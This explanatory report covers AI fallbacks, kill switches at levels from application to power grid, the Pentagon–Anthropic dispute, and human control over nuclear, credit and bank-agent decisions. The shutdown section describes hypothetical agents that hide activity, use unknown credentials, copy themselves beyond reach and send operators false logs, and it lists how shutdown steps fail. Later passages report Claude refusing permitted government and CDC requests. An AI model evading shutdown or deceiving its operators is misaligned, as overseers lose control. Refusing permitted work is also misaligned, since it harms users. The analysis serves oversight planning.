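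American banks created an arrangement called Sheltered Harbor to deal with this problem after joint exercises with the government exposed it. Each participating bank saves a protected copy of its customers' account data every night in a standard format, so that another system can restore basic services if the bank's own systems are down. Payments made since the last copy would still be missing. The Financial Stability Report similarly suggests a "stand-in facility" to deliver a minimum level of service, and says that such options might apply only to systems critical to the country's financial stability. That restriction makes sense because a full second system for every service would be very expensive.

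### Whether people can still do the work by hand

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and its AI holds 1% of them for review. An analyst who spends five minutes on each can check 96 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs about 104 analysts. To check every payment by hand with the AI off, it would need more than 10,400 analysts. Manual review can therefore replace the AI only for a small share of payments, and something else, probably a fixed rule, has to choose which ones. If the bank has cut the team to 20 because AI agents now do most of the reviews, the remaining analysts can check only about 0.2% of payments.

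Manual work has kept other services going. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Maersk's chairman said that staff had kept about 80% of its business moving during the ten-day rebuild. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants went back to paper, with help from retired employees who remembered how the work used to be done.

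All of these companies could call on people who had done the job without the computers. A bank that has used AI agents for ten years may have no such people, and its remaining staff will be out of practice. The AI Consortium has warned that the skills needed to run and govern AI are scarce, so the bank may struggle to find people to repair the agent as well as people to do its work.

Firms don't have to publish the results of their tests, so outsiders learn about fallbacks mostly when they fail. On 1 October 2020, a memory fault in one storage device stopped trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange for the whole day. A backup device was ready, but a wrong setting prevented the automatic switch to it. Earlier tests had not simulated that kind of fault. A test in which staff switch over by hand, at a quiet time and with the suppliers on the phone, can miss this sort of problem.

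Using the fallback for real work is a better test. The Prudential Regulation Authority allows tests on live systems but says testing shouldn't create a material risk of disruption, so a bank could start with a small share of its payments. On the earlier figures, sending 5% of payments through the fixed rules for an hour each week would cost about £1,500. If the bank skipped these tests and then found in an emergency that the rules didn't work, each hour without a working fallback would cost an extra £120,000.

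## Switches held by governments and AI suppliers

A bank with a tested fallback can safely switch off its own payment agent, but other parties can switch the agent off too. The company that supplies the AI model can withdraw it, the firm that rents out the computers can disconnect them, and a government may order either to do so. The bank might learn of the decision only when its payments stop.

### Where somebody can stop an AI system

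Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain that a shutdown can happen at many levels, from the software down to the power supply. Each level has an "intervention owner" with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the AI's developer nor its user. For a bank's AI agent, the main levels look roughly like this, with estimated times for an owner who is prepared and willing to act:

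| Level | Who controls the switch | How fast it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The bank | Seconds to minutes | Payments the agent has left half finished |
| Model access | The AI developer, or the company hosting the model | Minutes | Everything else the bank built on that model |
| Cloud | The cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The bank's other software on the same account |
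| Data centre | The building's operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' computers |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | Minutes at the grid connection, possibly days at the computers | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbours |

At most levels, the switch can be narrow or broad. A network company can block one address or cut the links between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them. At the application level, TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes revoking an agent's passwords and access keys and isolating it from other systems. The controls sit outside the model so that the agent can't disable them.

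The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking the criminal's access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator noticing may require several broader switches at once. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials may need to establish before they issue an order: where the incident comes from, which switch would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

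An official also needs less evidence to justify a less disruptive action. Suppose an agent may have been hijacked and, if so, is causing £10 million of damage an hour. Blocking its account would cost £10,000 an hour in lost service, and withdrawing the model from every customer would cost £5 million an hour. If either action would end the damage, then under the break-even rule for stopping a payment agent, blocking the account is worthwhile if the chance of a hijack exceeds 0.1%, but withdrawing the model is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 50%.

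Some researchers want to build the switch into the chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the possible controls on data centres. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who runs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggested to Hall a version in which each chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Such a chip is fail-safe, but hospitals and payment systems have to keep running. If the message failed to arrive in one minute out of every 1,000, each chip would be off for nearly nine hours a year.

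### Why cutting the electricity is slow

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could shut down an AI system both quickly and lawfully. The study considered a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. If a system threatened civilisation, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

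The study treats a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most expensive. Each earlier step can fail:

1. The developer or user monitors the AI, but it hides what it is doing.
2. They revoke its credentials, but it has others that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model, but copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the site, unless the operator refuses or can't be reached.
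5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the site, but they miss one of its connections.

In the study's hypothetical example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending the firm false logs. The original developer can't stop it because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues say that real agents have already obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

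The study identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Switching to it can also disrupt the grid for other users. In July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own supplies after a power line fault, and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators managed the surplus, but an official who disconnected a cluster of data centres without warning the operators would put the region's supply at risk.

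If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. Court action takes time, and an agent that can copy itself elsewhere faster than officials can find it would probably survive any power cut. A government that wants a usable switch would therefore gain more from an up-to-date list of the people who control the higher levels, and a judge available at night, than from new powers over the grid.

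### Who should be able to order a shutdown

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, written for Lawfare, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) ask who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They consider the answers "dangerously unclear".

The campaign group ControlAI wants both companies and governments to hold switches. Its *An AI 'Kill Switch'* argues that a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency may need to stop several companies' systems at once, but has no infrastructure for doing so. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial, but that the competitive and operational harm from a shutdown discourages a company from using one.

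The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to the security risks of building a kill switch into every AI system. An attacker who gained control of a national switch could stop AI in hospitals and banks at the same time, which is a good reason to keep the switches separate and require more than one person to operate each one.

Governments have reached different positions:

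- In Congress, the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in mid-September.
- In California, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch.
- The UK government refused in September to adopt one.

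A duty to maintain a switch is much easier to justify than a power to order its use. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building their own emergency stops. Feldgoise and colleagues note that some proposals would go further and let officials order a shutdown. Such a law needs to specify what evidence an official must have and how affected companies can appeal. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

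The US government has already used something close to a kill switch. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut down both models worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The article summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

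The order used export control law, which Congress did not design for shutting down a service that domestic customers also use. A better rule might let officials order a shutdown on reasonable suspicion, but make the order expire after 48 hours unless a judge extended it on stronger evidence. The judge should hear from customers as well as the developer, since a hospital could lose more from the shutdown than the company that made the model.

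### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also restrict what a customer does with a working model. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, while those restrictions were in place.

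That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so the contract was stricter than the Pentagon's own policy. The disagreement then became public:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
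| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws |
| 26 March | A federal court in California suspends the February orders and one of the designations |
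| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He later accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In response to the ultimatum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do".

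### What the supplier could switch off

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on military systems, and the government did not rebut this. The copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic can't see what users ask it. The restrictions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

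The government then shifted its argument to future versions, saying that Anthropic, which trains each new model, could introduce changes that would be hard to detect. The California court was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon tests every version before using it. The appeals court gave the concern more weight, reasoning that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

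Anthropic therefore had no emergency switch for the military's copies. It did have a slower form of control because, although the Pentagon could keep using an old copy, only Anthropic could train its replacement.

The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws:

| | California court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
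| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to retaliate for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Notice to Anthropic | It should have come first | Notice and a chance to reply afterwards were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

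The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but the two rulings are hard to reconcile on the facts. The California judge pointed out that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is odd if he believed the company might sabotage military software. The appeals court saw no need for a hostile motive, because the law it was applying covers what a supplier does, whatever the reason.

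The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear it.

### Whether a supplier may limit a lawful order

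The Pentagon's supporters argue that a private company should not control what a military may lawfully do. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, says the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such control creates in operations.

Michael said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, a commander would have needed a supplier's permission during an operation, and a commander defending a ship has no time to make that call. A restriction that applies from the start is better because the commander can plan around it and use another system.

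Anthropic's side of the argument is that a supplier knows from training and testing where its model fails. Similarly, a crane maker sets a maximum load, which still applies when a customer has a lawful reason to lift more. Anthropic justified its restriction on lethal autonomous warfare partly on these grounds, saying Claude could not yet do the job reliably. Independent tests could support or refute that claim. Replacing Claude with a model whose maker accepts every lawful use would not show that the new model is reliable enough.

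On mass surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a risk that tests could also examine. But the company also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Legislators are better placed than a supplier or a defence secretary to decide how the law should deal with this, although a company can still refuse to sell its product for a purpose it objects to.

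The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. In the March injunction, Lin (2026), the California judge, expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. The dispute is over what else the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

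Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. This could also make the military less safe, because a supplier that expects punishment for restricting its product has a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses that commanders need to know about before an operation. The majority's concern is also fair, because the Pentagon can't plan around a supplier whose next model may refuse work that the last one did. Both problems would shrink if contracts listed the prohibited uses and independent testers checked that each new version could still do the permitted work.

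### What a hospital, bank or military unit can lose

If a government can exclude a supplier at short notice, customers may lose a working model. After Trump's order, the agency that provides shared AI tools to the government suspended Claude the same day. The Department of Health and Human Services announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March its staff received instructions to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, suspended access on 3 March. Staff should have worked out which services relied on Claude before anybody switched it off.

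The Pentagon, which had stated the most serious concern about Claude, gave itself the longest time to replace it, up to six months. This was sensible, since the war with Iran began the day after the order.

On 27 February, Hegseth publicly ordered companies that did business with the armed forces to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even if the work was unrelated to the military. A bank with branches on army bases would have had to remove Claude from its fraud checks, and a hospital with a contract to treat soldiers would have had to remove it from its patient records. The California court found that Hegseth had no authority to order this.

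If suppliers can set limits, the main danger is that the AI refuses a request at a bad moment. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A hospital could get similar refusals when it asks about poisons or dangerous infections. The hospital can reduce this risk by getting the permitted uses in writing and testing each new version on its own cases before relying on it. A military unit needs to know well before a mission which tasks the supplier has ruled out.

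If a government can instead compel a supplier to allow every lawful use, the military unit gains access but takes on more of the risk. It may receive a model for a job the supplier considers unsafe, with only the military's own testing as evidence that the use is safe. Little might change for hospitals and banks, unless the supplier responded by leaving the market or withholding its best models.

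A customer's exposure also depends on where the model runs. A military unit with a copy on its own systems can keep using the model during a dispute if its commanders allow it. A bank that reaches the model over the internet can lose access within minutes. A contract that guarantees notice and continued access can't prevent a government order. A London bank with two American suppliers is protected against a fault at one of them, but not against a US government order that covers both.

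## Decisions kept out of automated optimisation

An organisation can decide in advance never to let an AI system make certain decisions, however well the system performs. Several governments have promised that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and European law restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

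In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In a briefing archived by The American Presidency Project, a US official said the two countries had never made this statement before. The commitment takes up one sentence of the readout, which doesn't define control or explain how either side could check the other's compliance.

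The next month, Congress put a related principle into the US defence act for 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, as recorded in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include checks that an order is genuine and the need for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no test, deadline or penalty. It also supports the use of AI in early-warning networks and planning, so software may shape what a president knows even if a person has to carry out the order.

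France and the United Kingdom have made a broader promise to keep human control of every action critical to "informing and executing" the decision. The UN General Assembly quoted their wording in its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice.

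The resolution is not binding. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. These votes don't show that they all want automated launches, since the United States, the United Kingdom and France were among 60 countries that had endorsed human control at a conference in Seoul in September 2024 (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

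The newest promise came from a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since an officer who only watches a countdown is involved without controlling the launch. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

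Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, points out that one country may take human control to mean a human in the loop and another a human on the loop. Read literally, "on the loop" would permit a system that launches unless somebody objects.

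### Credit scores and the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from leaving a decision entirely to software if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

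In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court rejected that argument because the applicant would otherwise have had no way to get an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have been required to.

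The ruling matters well beyond credit because the court considered what determined the outcome, not who formally issued the decision. A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on whatever the software recommends.

Britain has since relaxed its own version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate most significant decisions if people can contest them afterwards and get a human to intervene. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

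### Five reasons for keeping a decision

Irreversibility is a good reason to involve a person in a decision when the possible loss is large and waiting does less lasting harm than acting. People who want to reserve a decision for a person often argue that it can't be undone. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, for example. But a warship can't take back the shells it fires at an incoming missile either, and banks send millions of instant payments a day that they can't simply cancel. Failing to act can also do permanent harm, as when a crew waits for approval and loses the ship.

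Some decisions trade one group's loss against another's, as when a donated liver goes to one patient and others keep waiting. Since 2018, Britain has offered most livers from deceased donors according to a computed score, which estimates how much each patient would gain from a transplant over the next five years. Previously, transplant centres chose among their own patients, so a person's chances depended partly on where they lived, and few people would want to go back to that. The objection is to the five-year horizon, which ignores the decades that a younger patient might gain. People needed to debate the choice of horizon far more than the allocation of each liver.

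Sometimes people dispute the goal itself. When school exams in England were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used a statistical model to keep national results close to those of earlier years. The model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped the model four days after results day. The model had done roughly what ministers asked for, but the public disagreed with them about whether comparable results mattered more than fairness to a strong student at a school with a weak record. A more accurate model could not have settled that disagreement. Leaving the choice of goal to people was not enough to prevent it either, since ministers had chosen this one themselves. Publishing trial results beforehand might have started the argument while there was still time to change the model.

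A decision may also have no precedent in the data. A model trained on the Cold War's early-warning records, in which every alarm was false, would learn to dismiss a real attack too. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better than AI at interpreting context and reframing a problem in a crisis, though stress weakens human judgement. The lack of precedent is a reason to distrust learned predictions, but it doesn't rule out all automation. A stock market's circuit breaker halts trading after a 7% fall without needing any data on the cause.

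Finally, someone may have to answer to the people harmed. The loan applicant in the SCHUFA case had nobody to contest the decision with, because the bureau and the lender could each say the other was responsible. The Florence School of Banking and Finance similarly warns that when AI flags payments and freezes accounts, human oversight can become a checklist for keeping systems controllable, without allocating responsibility or helping customers contest a decision. A bank can let AI freeze accounts and still be answerable, but it needs a named manager who can explain a freeze, reverse it quickly and pay compensation. All of this is much harder to offer when the decision has killed someone.

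### Choosing the rule and applying it

These reasons can conflict with the need for speed, most clearly in automatic load shedding. Relays cut power within a second or so of a severe shortfall, and hardly anyone objects, even though the same reasons suggest that a person should decide. Cutting power to a district can kill someone who depends on medical equipment at home. It also spares some customers at the expense of others, and people disagree about who should lose power first.

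People accept the relays because planners and utilities made the contentious choices earlier. They reserved the choice of rule and delegated each application of it. Much of the disagreement about keeping humans in control becomes easier to resolve once it is clear which of the two somebody wants to reserve:

| Decision | Who chooses the rule | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic load shedding | Grid planners and utilities | Relays |
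| Market-wide trading halt | Exchanges and their regulator | Exchange software |
| Offering a donated liver | Health service committees | Software, though the surgeon can decline the organ |
| Refusing a loan in the EU | The lender | Software or staff, with a right to human intervention |
| Using a nuclear weapon | Political leaders, through war plans | A head of state or government |

People can challenge a fixed rule before it hurts anyone. The rule treats similar cases alike, and nobody can bend it for a friend. It also gives people warning, which nickel traders on the London Metal Exchange did not get. But it can fail in cases its drafters didn't foresee, such as the Texas circuits that powered the gas supply to power stations.

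Having people set the rule and a machine apply it works best when the trigger is something a device can measure, when most cases are similar, and when people notice mistakes soon enough to correct the rule. Load shedding meets these conditions fairly well, but the use of nuclear weapons meets none of them. Deciding that the country is under attack requires judging an enemy's intentions as well as reading sensors, no two crises are alike, and there may be no chance to revise the rule afterwards.

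Soviet designers built a system called Perimeter to order a nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were dead. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, they considered making it fully automatic, but the version that entered service in 1985 left the last step to officers in a bunker.

Planned air strikes fall in between, because a commander can set rules about target types and areas beforehand, but proportionality still requires a judgement about each attack. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. The provision would permit far more automation if that authority covers only the choice of rules than if it covers each strike.

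### Four grades of control in a bank

An organisation can automate some actions and require human approval for others. In Goujon's design, a bank would sort an agent's actions into four grades by amount, reversibility and risk. The agent would carry out reversible, low-stakes actions alone, and staff would check intermediate ones afterwards. A person would have to approve actions above a threshold before the agent took them, and the bank would bar the agent from some actions altogether.

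A bank could work out its thresholds roughly as follows. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of its actions wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors. A review then corrects an error in 0.4% of cases. Each review costs £4 in staff time, and approval beforehand costs another £4 in delays and wrongly refused payments. Let A be the amount and u the share of it that the bank could not get back after an error. A review afterwards can save only the recoverable part, so

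reviewing afterwards beats no review if 0.004 × A × (1 − u) > £4

approving beforehand beats reviewing afterwards if 0.004 × A × u > £4

approving beforehand beats no review if 0.004 × A > £8

The bank should therefore review an action afterwards if more than £1,000 would be recoverable. It should approve the action beforehand if more than £1,000 would be gone for good and the total is above £2,000. Everything else can run automatically:

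| Action | Amount | Share lost for good | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to a customer's card | £60 | 50% | Automatic |
| Transfer between a customer's own accounts | £20,000 | 0% | Reviewed afterwards |
| Payment to a new recipient abroad | £9,000 | 90% | Approved beforehand |
| Raising the agent's own spending limit | Unknown | Unknown | Excluded |

The £20,000 transfer gets lighter control than the £9,000 payment because the bank can reverse the transfer. A scheme based on amount alone would control the transfer more tightly. No calculation can grade a change to the agent's own limits, because the possible loss depends on what the agent does next. Such changes are therefore excluded, and the agent doesn't even draft them for someone to approve.

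The thresholds depend on how attentive the reviewers are. If they tire and catch only 20% of errors, just 0.1% of reviews correct an error, and all three thresholds quadruple. A bank worried about an overworked team should give it fewer payments to check, and only larger ones. Lowering the thresholds as a precaution would lengthen the queue and probably make the reviewers miss more errors.

Goujon's general rule on reversibility is stricter. An action counts as reversible only if someone has specified beforehand how to undo it and undoing it would take less than five minutes, a figure Goujon gives as a design target. Every other action, however small, goes to a person. Taken literally, this is impractical, because an agent could not send even a £5 instant payment on its own. Specifying beforehand how to undo an action is still worth copying, because it forces the bank to find out whether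 it could get the money back.

The design also includes a "capability envelope", which permits less critical actions in advance, within a defined scope, a quota and a short time limit. For example, staff could let an agent issue up to 200 refunds of at most £60 each before five o'clock, and could withdraw the permission at any moment. Staff would set the rule each day and the agent would apply it, with a maximum possible loss of £12,000.

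A scheme that grades decisions by the money involved will miss some serious harm. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Almost any such scheme would give that amount its lowest grade, but the EU's top court held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Freezing an account that holds £60 can leave someone unable to buy food over a weekend. A bank needs a separate scale for refusals and freezes, based on their effect on the customer. The Financial Stability Board's risk-based approval triggers would allow one.

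### Whether people should keep these decisions

People may make worse decisions than software. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examined bail decisions in New York City. In a simulation, an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk could have cut crime, including missed court dates, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. In other experiments, people have made a good system worse.

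The objection is largely right for decisions like these, because there are many of them, their results are known within months, and most people agree that missed court dates are bad. People would do more good by setting the rule, checking its results for different groups and hearing appeals than by deciding each case. But judging one system better than another requires a measure, and people sometimes disagree about which measure to use. For example, they may disagree about whether a city should spread a power cut evenly or protect its factories, and an accuracy score can't settle that.

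Waiting for a person to decide can also lead to deaths. When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% with each minute without resuscitation or a shock. Public defibrillators therefore determine automatically whether a shock is needed, and some models deliver it without anyone pressing a button. This permanent, life-or-death decision is a good one to delegate to a machine because doctors understand the measured heart rhythm well, manufacturers have tested the device on many recorded examples, and the patient is likely to die without treatment.

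Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin applied the argument about delay to nuclear weapons in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They wrote that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, so the United States should consider an AI system that detects an attack and directs a response the president has chosen in advance. The shortage of time is real, but the system would have to recognise a kind of attack that has never happened, and one false alarm could kill millions of people. Submarines are a safer way to gain time. An enemy is unlikely to find them all at sea, so a president can wait to see whether an attack is real and still be able to retaliate.

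The hardest objection to answer is that a person can make the final choice and still have little control over the decision. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options generated by an algorithm. If the list leaves out a phone call to the other side, a president may never consider one. War on the Rocks argues that AI's hidden errors or speed can raise the risk of escalation whether or not a human stays in the loop. NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough.

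From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick out childcare benefit claims for checking, and non-Dutch nationality raised a claim's risk score. An official reviewed each claim the model picked but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), was given no information about why it had scored high. The model was only one part of a scandal in which the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

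An organisation can at least measure how much an AI's recommendation affects a decision. It could give 50 officers the same exercise, telling half that the AI recommends a strike and half that it recommends waiting. If 22 of the 25 officers in the first group approve the strike and only 4 of the 25 in the second do, the recommendation has moved the approval rate by 72 percentage points. By any reasonable reading, those officers "draw strongly" on the AI. This is fine when the advice is sound, so the exercise should include cases where it is plainly wrong. In a similar test by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets seldom followed bad advice, though the test was only a game.

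Improving the information behind a decision to use nuclear weapons helps more than strengthening the promise that a human will make it. The United States has long tried to confirm a missile attack with both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles in flight. If one AI model interpreted data from both, a single error could make them appear to agree. The French and British commitment covers this danger because it includes the actions that inform the decision, whereas the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on mentions only the decision. To apply the broader wording, a government could keep at least one of the two warnings free of AI and make sure that the president's advisers see it separately.
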